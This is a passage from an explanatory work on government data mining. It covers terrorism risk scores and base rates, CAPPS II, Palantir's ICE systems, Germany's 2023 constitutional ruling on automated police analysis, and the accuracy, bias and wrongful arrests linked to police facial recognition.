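### The base-rate argument

Jeff Jonas, who wrote NORA, became a prominent critic of terrorism scores. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) object to searching the whole population for people who fit a pattern, but support searches that begin with a known suspect. They point out that in August 2001 even a private investigator with a subscription to a data broker might have found the hijacker Nawaf al-Hazmi through his driving licence, car registration or telephone listing.

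Their first reason is that terrorist attacks follow no reliable pattern. Companies train fraud models on many thousands of known frauds a year, but major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years, and each is different. Their second reason is that the base rate, the share of people who are plotting an attack, is extremely low, so even a very accurate score flags mostly innocent people.

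The same imaginary score catches 99 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else.

| | Card payments | People |
|---|---|---|
| Number scored | 200 million | 200 million |
| Real cases | 200,000 frauds | 1,000 plotters |
| Real cases caught | 198,000 | 990 |
| Wrongly flagged | 199,800 | 199,999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 50% | About 0.5% |

The score is equally accurate at flagging fraudulent payments and plotters. A bank that phones customers about flagged payments finds a fraud in about half its calls, but investigators have to look into about 200 innocent people for every plotter they find, and they still miss ten plotters.

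A real terrorism score would probably do far worse. Jonas and Harper cite an account in which Seisint's founder, Hank Asher, narrowed a list to the 1,200 people he considered most dangerous, five of whom were hijackers. By their count, he was wrong more than 99 per cent of the time, even though he was working after the attack and knew who had carried it out.

Jonas had a commercial interest in the argument, because his employer, IBM, sold software for following links from known suspects. But the arithmetic is correct, and his main opponent accepted it.

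Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, told a Senate committee that critics had misunderstood how agencies would use a score. It would only help them decide whom to check next, and each check would be more careful than the last. Suppose investigators in the example apply a second test that again catches 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the remaining innocent people. About 980 plotters and 2,000 innocent people would still be suspects, so roughly one suspect in three would be a plotter.

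Taipale also disputed the claim that data mining has too few examples to learn from. Attacks are rare, he argued, but the activities that precede them, such as identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases, are more common, and an agency could build a separate model for each. He noted that Jonas himself had written that data mining could help officials decide which of several hundred thousand people with expired visas to investigate first.

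The reply works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. If both rely on the same wrong address, the second will repeat the error. The first stage also needs records on everyone.

A score that only ranks people for further checks must also have mild consequences. Taipale said a match should never automatically trigger a serious penalty. The yellow category in CAPPS II arguably met his condition, since it meant a few more minutes of searching. The red category did not, because the passenger would lose the boarding pass before anyone investigated.

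Banks can also check their fraud scores with customers, which is hard to reproduce when screening travellers. A customer called about a flagged payment usually knows at once whether it was genuine, and the bank can use the answer to improve the model. Airport staff who search a passenger and find nothing do not learn whether the score was wrong.

### How Congress intervened

Congress ordered GAO to examine CAPPS II against eight requirements. In February 2004 GAO found that TSA had fully met only one, by setting up an internal oversight board. TSA had not established that the databases were accurate, finished its protections against abuse or created a process for passengers to appeal. TSA cancelled the programme that August, and its head, David Stone, called it "dead", according to Business Travel News' *WashingtonWire* (2004).

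Congress then barred the department from spending money to deploy CAPPS II, its replacement Secure Flight, or any successor until GAO certified that the system met requirements on privacy and cost. This oversight was effective because the agency could not avoid the condition by renaming the programme. GAO found Secure Flight unfinished in 2005 and again in 2006, when TSA suspended development. The version TSA proposed in 2007 only compared passengers with terrorist watch lists. It used no commercial data and assigned no risk scores, as the National Academies' *Illustrative Government Data Mining Programs and Activity* confirms.

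But the ban did not cover tests. TSA tested Secure Flight on June 2004 passenger records, together with data on the same people from Acxiom and two other brokers, eWEEK reported. The department's privacy office later found that the public notices about this testing did not match what TSA had done.

Those responsible for the earlier transfers also faced few consequences. In 2005 the department's inspector general found that TSA had misinformed the public, the media and Congress about its role in obtaining passenger data, according to CBS News. He attributed the false statements to officials' incomplete understanding of the facts. The DHS Privacy Office's *Secure Flight Report* (2006) notes that his review of fourteen transfers found no violation of the Privacy Act, which governs personal records held by federal agencies.

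Congress also used its control of spending against Total Information Awareness, a project DARPA began in 2002 to look for terrorist plots in records such as car rentals, airline tickets and visa applications. In September 2003, Congress prohibited funding for the project as a whole, but the same law let unspecified parts continue in the classified budget. The law restricted the use of those parts on US citizens, though the public could not see whether agencies complied.

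Taipale (2003), in *Data Mining and Domestic Security*, argued that stopping government-funded research of this kind would eventually harm privacy, because agencies would adopt other tools without built-in protections. The loss of the project's privacy research gives his argument some support, but it is at least as good a reason to keep the research in public as to keep the project.

MATRIX ended because its federal funding ran out, not because of any law. Florida and other participating states began negotiating to keep its search software for their own use.

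### LexisNexis and the limits of credit-reporting law

LexisNexis bought Seisint in July 2004, while the MATRIX pilot was still running. LexisNexis now sells large amounts of personal data to law enforcement. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement planned to pay millions of dollars more for continued access to this data. The agency can feed the data into a system built by Palantir, and the users include the agency's deportation branch.

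Cancelling a programme has a limited effect on the data behind it. Congress could stop TSA from using brokers' records to screen passengers, but the brokers still owned the records and could sell them to another agency for another purpose. LexisNexis has many sources, so the records that now reach immigration officers do not necessarily include any from MATRIX.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 allows a credit bureau to supply a report only for certain purposes. People can see their reports and dispute mistakes, and a lender that rejects someone because of a report must say so.

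However, the Act's coverage depends largely on what the information is for. It applies to reports that companies use, expect to be used, or collect for use in decisions about matters such as credit, insurance and employment. A broker can sell someone's address history to police as a tool for finding people, forbid customers to use it for lending, and maintain that the Act does not apply. Brokers have also long sold "credit header" data (the names, addresses and other identifying details at the top of a credit report) on the basis that these details do not indicate whether a person repays debts. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to bring many brokers and much of this data under the Act, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

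The Act also makes exceptions for security agencies. Since 2001 it has let agencies that investigate international terrorism obtain full credit reports without a judge's approval if they certify in writing that they need them.

The Privacy Act of 1974 mainly covers records that a federal agency or its contractor keeps, so it gives people little access to a data broker's own files. Under CAPPS II, TSA would have held the broker's score but not the records behind it. A passenger who asked TSA for an explanation could have learned that the score was low, but not that the broker had an old address on file. It was also unclear whether the Act applied to the American Airlines transfer. Nuala O'Connor Kelly, the Department of Homeland Security's chief privacy officer, told The Washington Times that the law was "murky" if the four companies holding the passenger records were not TSA contractors.

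## Palantir, from payment fraud to police and immigration data

PayPal's co-founder Peter Thiel recalls in *Zero to One* (2014) that the online payment company was losing more than $10 million a month to fraud in 2000, because thieves worked out each new automatic check within an hour or two and changed tactics. The engineers therefore wrote a program that picked out the most suspicious payments and displayed them clearly to staff, who made the final decision. The engineers called it Igor, after a Russian fraudster who had boasted that they would never stop him.

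Thiel thought intelligence analysts could find terrorists in a similar way, and Palantir grew out of that idea. He dates its founding to 2004, but the company's stock market filings give 2003. In the usual account, PayPal engineer Nathan Gettings and two young Stanford computer scientists, Joe Lonsdale and Stephen Cohen, built the prototype, and Alex Karp joined soon afterwards as chief executive. The people and method Palantir shared with PayPal are well documented, but a transfer of code is not. Coster says the founders worked from PayPal's software, whereas Thiel says they reused only the approach. Thiel's version fits better with the ownership of Igor, which passed to eBay when it bought PayPal in 2002.

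In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment firm, put about $2 million into Palantir. Thiel and his venture fund put in around $30 million, Forbes reported in 2013, so In-Q-Tel mattered mainly for the access it provided. Intelligence analysts tried the software in pilots, and Palantir's engineers kept revising it to address their complaints. According to Forbes, the CIA was Palantir's only customer from 2005 to 2008.

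Palantir is therefore a borderline case of a commercial tool. PayPal developed the method to protect its business, but intelligence analysts shaped the product, Gotham, before any business bought it. Palantir later sold software to banks and developed Foundry, a platform for companies. By 2019, slightly more than half of Palantir's revenue came from businesses.

This history weakens one of the usual arguments for buying commercial software, that it has already been proven in use. PayPal soon learned whether its staff had judged a payment correctly, because customers complained about charges they had not made. An analyst following links between suspects rarely gets such a clear answer. The CIA's years of using Gotham are evidence that analysts found it helpful, but not of how often it led them to the wrong person.

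### How the software joins databases

A police force might have a vehicle register, a file of parking payments and a list of bookings for public halls, each with its own formats and column names. Palantir's software maps all three onto a common set of objects, such as people, vehicles and events, and records the links between those objects. For example, the register's "keeper" column becomes a link between a person and a vehicle. Entity resolution, the technique behind NORA, helps decide which entries describe the same person.

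An officer can then search everything at once, open a page about one person, and chart that person's links to others. The force decides which officers can see which data, and the software logs what they do.

The vehicle register lists Maria Silva as the owner of a car. The parking file shows the car on Mill Street every Thursday from seven until half past eight. Alcoholics Anonymous is booked into the Mill Street hall at that time. The police force holds all three records lawfully, and none of them mentions Silva's health, but together they suggest that she has a drinking problem. That inference may be wrong, because she might sing in a choir next door.

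### ImmigrationOS and ELITE

Palantir (2026) says in a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used its software since Barack Obama's first term, including to investigate people smuggling and drug trafficking. ICE's main Palantir system is Investigative Case Management. According to AFSC (2026), a Quaker organisation critical of the company, it combines people's immigration and employment histories, biometrics, locations, financial activity and number plates with data brokers' information on their social media profiles and relatives. Wancore also lists eye colour, scars and tattoos. The ACLU points out that officers can use the system for research as well as for keeping case files.

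The current contract for this system dates from 2022 and was originally worth about $17 million. ICE had raised its value five times, once by $19 million, before April 2025. That month it added $30 million for a new platform, the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS), with a prototype due by 25 September, as Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025) reported. The money covered only the first five and a half months of a two-year task, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*.

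According to the American Immigration Council's *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir, a New AI System*, ImmigrationOS helps ICE decide whom to deport first, tracks people who leave the country voluntarily, and organises deportations from identification to removal. ICE prioritises "violent criminals" and people who have overstayed their visas, but the Council could not establish which data or criteria identify someone as a violent criminal.

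Palantir also developed an app called Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, or ELITE. 404 Media's *'ELITE'* reported in January 2026 that the app maps people ICE might deport, with a dossier on each and a "confidence score" that estimates whether the person's current address is right. Some of the address data comes from the health department, according to the instructions published in 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. Cox found that ICE also wanted to feed LexisNexis data into a Palantir system.

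The government describes ELITE much more narrowly. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory*, a public list of the department's AI systems, ELITE has been in operation since June 2025 and uses commercially available language models to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants. Such models therefore reach immigration officers through Palantir. The department first presumed that the system was "high-impact", a label that requires extra risk management under White House rules, but then decided that it was not. It reasoned that ELITE produces only tidied-up addresses, which officers check before they act.

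But an address can determine whose door officers knock on. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites sworn testimony that ICE also uses ELITE to find "target rich" areas. If officers choose a neighbourhood because the map shows many possible targets there, the system's output affects everyone they stop in it, including people who were never on the map. The department's reasoning does not cover that use.

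#### The missing privacy assessment

The Intercept's *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (2026) reported in September that no privacy impact assessment for ELITE had been published, although the department's inventory lists the app as handling personal information. Five ICE officials said the app came as standard on every deportation officer's phone, and one officer said new recruits could open it before their background checks were complete. ICE had hired more than 12,000 people in a rapid expansion. Neither the department nor Palantir responded to The Intercept's questions.

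Figures from Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief privacy officer of the department, suggest a wider decline. Her office published 228 assessments in her three and a half years there, but the department published one in the past year, according to Direct Message News' *ICE gave 12,000 new hires access to a surveillance tool* (2026). The law also requires an assessment when an agency substantially changes its technology, and putting a searchable map of targets on thousands of phones looks like such a change, even if older assessments of the case management system and ICE's enforcement database already cover the records, as the department might argue.

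The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act may also apply. It requires federal agencies that match their records in certain programmes to have a written agreement, and to notify people and let them contest the information before acting against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public record of such an agreement or notice for ELITE, but too little is known about the system to establish whether the Act covers it.

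#### Palantir's answer

Palantir denies that it is building a master database of people in the United States. In its letter to EFF, the company says that each customer's installation is legally and technically separate, and that ICE brings in data it already has access to. The Privacy Act, government oversight and agreements between departments govern what the departments share. Palantir also argues that its software aids accountability, because investigators can trace abuse through an "indelible audit log" of everything users do.

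These features are valuable. An officer who looks up a former partner in a paper file may leave no trace, but an auditor can find the same search in a logged system. However, the log is useful only if someone with authority reads it, and ICE controls both the log and the access rights. If ICE gives unvetted recruits access to ELITE, the software will record their searches as authorised. Separate installations also would not prevent ICE from assembling a very broad collection of data within its own.

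The handling of data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, tested these safeguards. WRVO's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a federal judge allowed health officials to share certain details from Medicaid records with ICE. The following month, officials improperly sent data about millions of people to ICE, which passed it to Palantir. The public learned of the transfer to Palantir in July from a court motion by more than 20 state attorneys general who were suing the government, rather than through the log or the data-sharing agreement. Palantir told NPR that the dataset had been purged.

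Palantir also disputes accounts of how ICE uses ELITE. It says the tool is for finding specific people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges, and denies that its purpose is to identify places where many potential detainees might live. EFF responded with sworn testimony from Oregon that officers used ELITE to decide where to conduct sweeps. It also cited the user guide, which includes instructions for operators on "Special Operations" to turn off filters so that the map displays every target in a dataset. Palantir may be describing the main purpose accurately, but the guide shows that the wider search is a feature of the tool, not something officers improvised.

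The range of data continues to grow. Knutson (2026) reported in October that ICE had given Palantir voter data (*ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel's Palantir, new documents show*). Kimery (2026) identifies ELITE as the planned destination (*ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery*). People registered to vote to take part in elections, so using their data in ELITE would be a clear case of function creep.

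### The German constitutional judgment

German courts have examined this kind of software much more closely. The police of Hesse, a German state, bought Gotham in 2017 and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The state parliament did not pass a law specifically for it until 2018. Hamburg copied most of that law's wording in 2019 but never used the power it granted.

*Automated data analysis* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2023), a judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, describes the system. The system drew automatically on three police databases, including a case-management system for all proceedings. It also used telephone traffic data, messages between police stations and the contents of seized phones. Officers could request other sources, including social media data if a court approved. 2,099 people had access to the system and used it in about 14,000 cases a year.

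Hesse's government argued, much as American agencies had after September 2001, that police could miss signs of danger when data was held in separate databases. It cited the neo-Nazi group NSU, whose murders across Germany had exposed serious problems in how police shared information. The court accepted that joining the data was a legitimate aim and that no less intrusive method would be as effective, but it objected that the two laws required too little before police could do it.

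#### What the court decided

Eleven people brought the complaints. On 16 February 2023 the court held that automated analysis interferes with the right to informational self-determination of everyone whose data the police process, even if the police collected all of it lawfully. This right protects people's control over the use of their personal data.

The court gave two grounds. First, if police obtained data by a particularly intrusive method, they may generally reuse it for another purpose only if that purpose is important enough to justify collecting the data that way again. Second, analysis can produce knowledge that was in none of the original files, like the conclusion about Maria Silva's Thursdays. The court reasoned that the older rules on purpose dated from a time when officers compared records by hand, which limited how much they could learn. Because software removes that limit,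 the law has to set a new one.

The required justification therefore depends on what the law allows the software to do. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's summary of the ruling, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), sets out how the requirement varies.

| What the law allows | What police need to justify it |
|---|---|
| Serious intrusion, such as detailed profiles from almost unlimited data | An identifiable danger to something as important as life, limb or liberty |
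| Less serious intrusion, because the law limits the data and methods | An identifiable danger to interests of considerable weight, or a looser threshold if the interest is exceptionally important |
| Nothing that police could not realistically learn by hand, only more slowly | Compliance with the rules on purpose may be enough |
| A search for dangerous places that produces no information about individuals | Compliance with the rules on purpose may be enough |

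Both laws allowed the most serious kind of intrusion. They did not limit the types of data or the methods, and did not separate suspects from people with no connection to a crime. Police could create a comprehensive profile "with just one click", and were allowed to do so to prevent listed offences even without an identifiable danger.

Hesse's police said they followed a stricter practice and always started from a crime that someone had committed or was suspected of committing. The court replied that this practice still did not require an identifiable danger. The judges assessed everything the laws' wording allowed, including automated predictions of how dangerous someone was, even though the software could not yet do all of it. The ruling therefore also covers later versions of the product.

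The court said police may use self-learning AI systems only with special safeguards, because even experts may be unable to reconstruct how such a system reached a result. It also warned that when software comes from private companies or foreign states, outsiders might manipulate or access the data unnoticed.

Hamburg's provision became void immediately. Hesse could keep using its own until 30 September 2023, under conditions. Officers needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime, and had to expect similar crimes that would threaten lives or the security of the state. They had to explain this in writing every time and leave out data from bugged homes, tapped phones, undercover investigators and similar sources.

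The judgment left in place the separate power to analyse data to avert a danger, which accounted for about 2,000 of Hesse's 14,000 cases a year. The court did not review that power, the procedural safeguards or the oversight arrangements, because the complainants had not argued those points in enough detail.

#### The laws since 2023

Hesse amended its law in June 2023, before the deadline. In *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023), Germany's data protection authorities (DSK) had called on police and intelligence agencies to respect the ruling. The law professor Tobias Singelnstein, who represented complainants in the first case, has filed a constitutional complaint against the amended law, challenging its new grounds for analysis and several of the rules meant to limit them.

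The judgment also encouraged other legislatures to act. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of state and federal legislation with widely varying rules. By September 2026, constitutional complaints were pending against two of the new laws. In 2025, the federal interior ministry drafted bills that would let the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police analyse data in this way.

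According to Bäuerle, the judgment follows nearly three dozen earlier decisions on the information powers of security agencies in which the court also demanded improvements instead of rejecting a method outright. Such a ruling protects people because police must work within limits that a court can enforce. Legislators can also use it as a model for authorising the software, including in states that had no such law.

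The United States still differs considerably. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned how police obtain records from companies, while the German court also regulates what police do with records they already have, which is where software like Palantir's has its main effect.

### Dependence on one supplier

An agency that uses Palantir keeps its original databases, but it would find it harder to replace the mappings between them, the screens and procedures its staff have learned, and the links to other systems. Each new data source it connects makes changing suppliers more expensive.

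ICE used this kind of dependence to justify the ImmigrationOS award. It claimed an urgent need and argued that only Palantir could deliver the system in time, so it added the work to the existing contract without competition. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues acknowledge that the deadline and Palantir's experience with ICE's systems may have made this lawful, but they object that an agency could then use its earlier purchases to justify every later one. Adding work to an old contract also produces a thinner public record than a new competition would, and it remains unclear which contract ICE used to obtain ELITE.

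Agencies can still stop using Palantir. ICE ran a Gotham-based analysis system called FALCON, unrelated to the card-fraud software, and replaced it with an in-house system in 2022, according to 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database*. An agency with enough engineers, money and time can therefore build its own tools, although the federal preference for commercial products now discourages this.

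In October 2026, however, ICE cancelled a planned competition, worth $5 million to $10 million, for the system that tracks the screening of visa holders, and chose Palantir's Foundry (Tang, 2026, *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*). The published justification gives no price, schedule or reason for the choice. In 2022 an audit found problems with the records that ICE has yet to resolve, and new software alone will not correct them.

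Palantir is also a foreign supplier in Germany, which makes the court's warning about outside access more pressing. Bavaria's police commissioned the Fraunhofer research institute to inspect the source code, and it reported in 2023 that it had found no hidden access points. That is reassuring about the version it examined, but Palantir regularly updates its software.

A state can become dependent on a product before installing it. In 2025 the police of Baden-Württemberg signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth about €25 million, although the state had no law that allowed them to use the software. The state parliament passed one that November. If it had refused, the state would have been paying for software its police could not lawfully use.

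## Facial recognition in American and European policing

Palantir's software joins records that already include a name, an address or a number plate. With facial recognition, police can start with only a photograph of a stranger, find a name, and use it to look up whatever else they hold on that person.

Police use facial recognition in two ways. In a search after the event, an investigator compares a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, with stored photographs of known people. In live scanning, software compares the face of everyone who walks past a camera with a watch list of people the police want to find.

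American defence and intelligence agencies paid for much of the early research. In the 1960s the computer scientist Woodrow Bledsoe worked on matching faces for an intelligence agency that let him publish little about it. In 1993 the Pentagon began a programme called FERET, which collected thousands of photographs and tested rival methods on them. Casinos bought early products in the late 1990s to spot known cheats, and shops later bought them to spot shoplifters. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research body, was still offering prizes in 2017. According to *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)*, the Chinese company Yitu won $25,000 for matching faces from video against 691,282 portraits. Although the technology began with the state, Amazon and Clearview AI, the two most controversial suppliers, first sought business customers.

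### How face matching works

Patrick Grother, who tests face-matching software at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how it works in *Face Recognition* (2026). The software finds the face in a picture and aligns it. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, called an embedding or template. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people until two pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people do not.

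Real lists usually have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the comparison. Suppose a suspect's photograph gives (0.6, 0.8), and two stored photographs give (0.8, 0.6) and (1.0, 0.0). A common method multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The first stored photograph scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the second scores 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.0 = 0.6. If the system's owner has set the threshold at 0.9, only the first counts as a match.

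Each developer of facial recognition software scores the similarity of photographs on its own scale, so NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading scores as probabilities. A score of 0.96, for example, does not mean a 96 per cent chance that the photographs show the same person. A stricter threshold for declaring a match means fewer false matches but more missed ones.

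Many police searches use no similarity threshold. The software lists the most similar faces, perhaps eight or fifty, and an officer judges them. This can find a suspect from a poor picture, but it also produces a list of candidates when the suspect isn't in the database.

### Why large searches produce false matches

Apple says a random stranger has about one chance in a million of unlocking someone's phone by face. That is accurate enough for a phone, which makes one comparison at a time, but a police search repeats the comparison for every stored photograph.

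If *f* is the chance that one comparison gives a false match and *N* is the number of photographs searched, a search produces *N* × *f* false matches on average. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, as the 2022 NIST note *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* explains.

| Photographs searched | Average false matches if *f* is 1 in a million | Average false matches if *f* is 1 in a billion |
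|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (a watch list) | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 12 million (a large police collection) | 12 | 0.012 |
| 50 billion (pictures from the web) | 50,000 | 50 |

Live scanning searches a short watch list, but repeats the search for every passer-by. With 10,000 people on the list and three million passers-by, the one-in-a-million rate would give 30,000 false alerts, and the one-in-a-billion rate would give 30.

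These figures are rough. NIST notes that a significant minority of search algorithms work differently, and that some of them do not produce more false matches as the database grows. A database collected from the web also holds many pictures of the same people, so 50 false matches might show only 20 different people. But a bigger database is more likely to include someone who looks very much like the suspect, and the closer the resemblance, the harder it is for an officer to notice the mistake.

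### Amazon Rekognition

Amazon launched Rekognition in 2016 as one of its cloud services. Customers upload pictures and pay a small fee for each one the software analyses. Media companies could use it to label celebrities in their footage, and other businesses could use it to verify users' identities.

The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was an early police customer and uploaded about 300,000 booking photographs. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the office had paid about $700 for the upload and was paying about $7 a month for searches. Spending this small rarely needs a tender or a vote, so an elected council might never hear of it.

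In 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members. People of colour made up nearly 40 per cent of the false matches, but only about 20 per cent of Congress. The ACLU had used the default threshold of 80 per cent, and Amazon replied that police should use 99 per cent. The higher threshold would have removed many of the errors, but it was only advice, and a sheriff's office that used Rekognition said it didn't set a threshold.

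Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's face matching for a year in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. It said this might give Congress time to pass rules. Congress passed none, and in 2021 Amazon extended the suspension indefinitely. Police could still go to other suppliers.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, founded in New York in 2017, supplied photographs along with its face-matching software, whereas Rekognition customers had to supply their own. Clearview copied billions of pictures from social media and other websites without asking the people in them, and stored a template of each face with a link to the picture's source. An officer who uploaded a picture could identify a suspect who had never been arrested, or a witness or victim.

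Clearview courted private clients and investors before it concentrated on police. Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel invested $200,000. The company pitched the product to property firms, banks and casinos, and let investors and their friends try it. In early 2020, BuzzFeed News obtained a client list that included staff at Macy's, Walmart and Best Buy, many of them using the product on a trial basis.

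Clearview gave officers free trials and encouraged them to run many searches and invite colleagues, much as a consumer app would. BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that people at about 1,800 public bodies had used or tried its software, often without their superiors' knowledge. New York's police department said it had no formal relationship with Clearview, although its officers had run thousands of searches.

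The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2021 that 13 of the 14 federal agencies using outside face-matching systems did not track which of these systems their employees used. One agency first told GAO that its employees used none, then polled them and found they had run more than 1,000 searches.

In 2023, GAO published a second audit, covering seven agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments. All seven had begun using face-matching services without requiring training, and their staff had made about 60,000 searches under those conditions. At the FBI, only 10 of the 196 people with access to one service had completed a course the bureau recommended. Training matters more for face matching than for most software because the officer makes the final comparison.

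### What the accuracy tests show

The best software is now very good at finding people in clear photographs. NEC, a Japanese company, had an error rate of 0.07 per cent when searching 12 million mugshots in NIST's March 2025 results, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced in August 2026 that it had taken first place in the same test, and that its errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs had fallen by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry.

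Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with portraits of 12 million other people. In 2026, leading algorithms could find it using a photo of him in full profile. He expects a search to succeed every time if the algorithm is recent, the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old, and the new photo is of reasonable quality.

Police often search for a suspect who may not be in the database, or use a security camera image in which the face is small, blurred and seen from above. Grother shows that very low-resolution pictures of two different people can get high similarity scores, so a bad photograph may produce a convincing false match instead of no match.

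Error rates also vary between demographic groups. In a 2019 study, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images and found that many gave far more false matches for Asian and Black faces than for white ones. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false match rates differ even with pristine images, because an algorithm may generally give higher similarity scores to pairs of images from one group. This can happen when the training data contains too few examples of that group.

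At one fixed threshold, an algorithm in Grother's slides wrongly matched about one in 24,000 pairs of young Polish men and one in 1,550 pairs of young Ghanaian men. NIST's leaderboard guide describes another algorithm whose searches gave false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women, partly because the test database held more than three times as many East Asian women. But for a different algorithm on the same database, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women, so an agency can avoid much of the problem by choosing its algorithm carefully. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) found in September that the differences persist.

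In tests published in December 2025, the facial recognition software that British police use to search their national database gave false matches at one setting in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The Guardian reported that police leaders had earlier raised the threshold for a match to reduce this bias. The share of searches that gave a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent, and the leaders reversed the change after forces complained of losing leads.

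### Solved cases and wrongful arrests

Investigators have used facial recognition to solve serious crimes. In 2019 Indiana's state police used Clearview to identify a gunman from a bystander's video within 20 minutes. He had no driving licence and no adult arrest record, so government photographs would not have helped. The same year, federal agents used Clearview to search for a man pictured in a child abuse investigation. It found him in the background of a stranger's Instagram photograph from a trade show in Las Vegas, and a court later sentenced him to 35 years in prison.

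New York police detectives requested 9,850 facial recognition searches in 2019 and received 2,510 possible matches, including 68 in murder cases. The department did not report how many of these leads ended in a conviction or pointed to the wrong person.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The state police had run a blurred picture from the shop's camera through facial recognition software, which ranked his old driving licence photograph ninth among the candidates. A detective put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who chose Williams. She had watched the video but had not seen the theft. The police held him for about 30 hours before comparing him properly with the picture, and prosecutors then dropped the case.

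The line-up was not independent evidence. The software had picked out Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so someone who knew the thief only from the video was likely to pick him too.

In June 2024 Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to new rules for its police. The rules provide strong oversight and a federal court can enforce them, but they apply only in Detroit. Police there may not arrest someone on a facial recognition result alone, or on a line-up that directly follows from one. The department must also train officers in the technology's weaknesses and review every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

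CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition by June 2026. That is few compared with the number of searches, but the true total is probably higher because police often do not tell defendants that software identified them, and someone who accepts a plea bargain may never find out. In most of the known cases the person arrested was Black, and in nearly all of the known cases an officer skipped a simple check, such as whether the suspect had been in the area.

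In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky considered a wrongful-arrest suit over a face recognition match. A detective in the city of Florence had allegedly relied solely on the match to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio as a cheque fraudster, although his department's policy allowed matches only as leads. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. The suit is still at an early stage, but other officers now have a reason to corroborate a match before they act on it.

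### Live scanning in Britain

Britain's police have gone further with live facial recognition than most in Europe. London's Metropolitan Police park a van in a busy street, put up signs, and compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list prepared for the day. If the software reports a match, officers nearby decide whether to stop the person. The force says it almost immediately deletes the facial templates of people who do not match.

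Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the early trials and reported in 2019 that only eight of 42 matches were verifiably correct. The force's own report for the year to September 2025 shows far better results, with more than three million faces scanned, 962 arrests and ten false alerts. Each scanned face is compared with many faces on a watchlist, so an error rate of one in a million comparisons would have produced far more false alerts. The force must therefore be using much stricter settings.

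Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure bias, but the pattern is consistent with NIST's results. The arrest total does not show how many of those people officers would have found without the software. In February 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black anti-knife-crime worker, near London Bridge after the software misidentified him. They held him for about half an hour and asked for his fingerprints, even though he showed them identification.

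No statute deals specifically with police use of facial recognition in England and Wales. Forces have relied on their general common-law powers and on data protection, equality and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to scan. The court also found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased. It did not object to live facial recognition in itself, and police resumed using it under more detailed policies.

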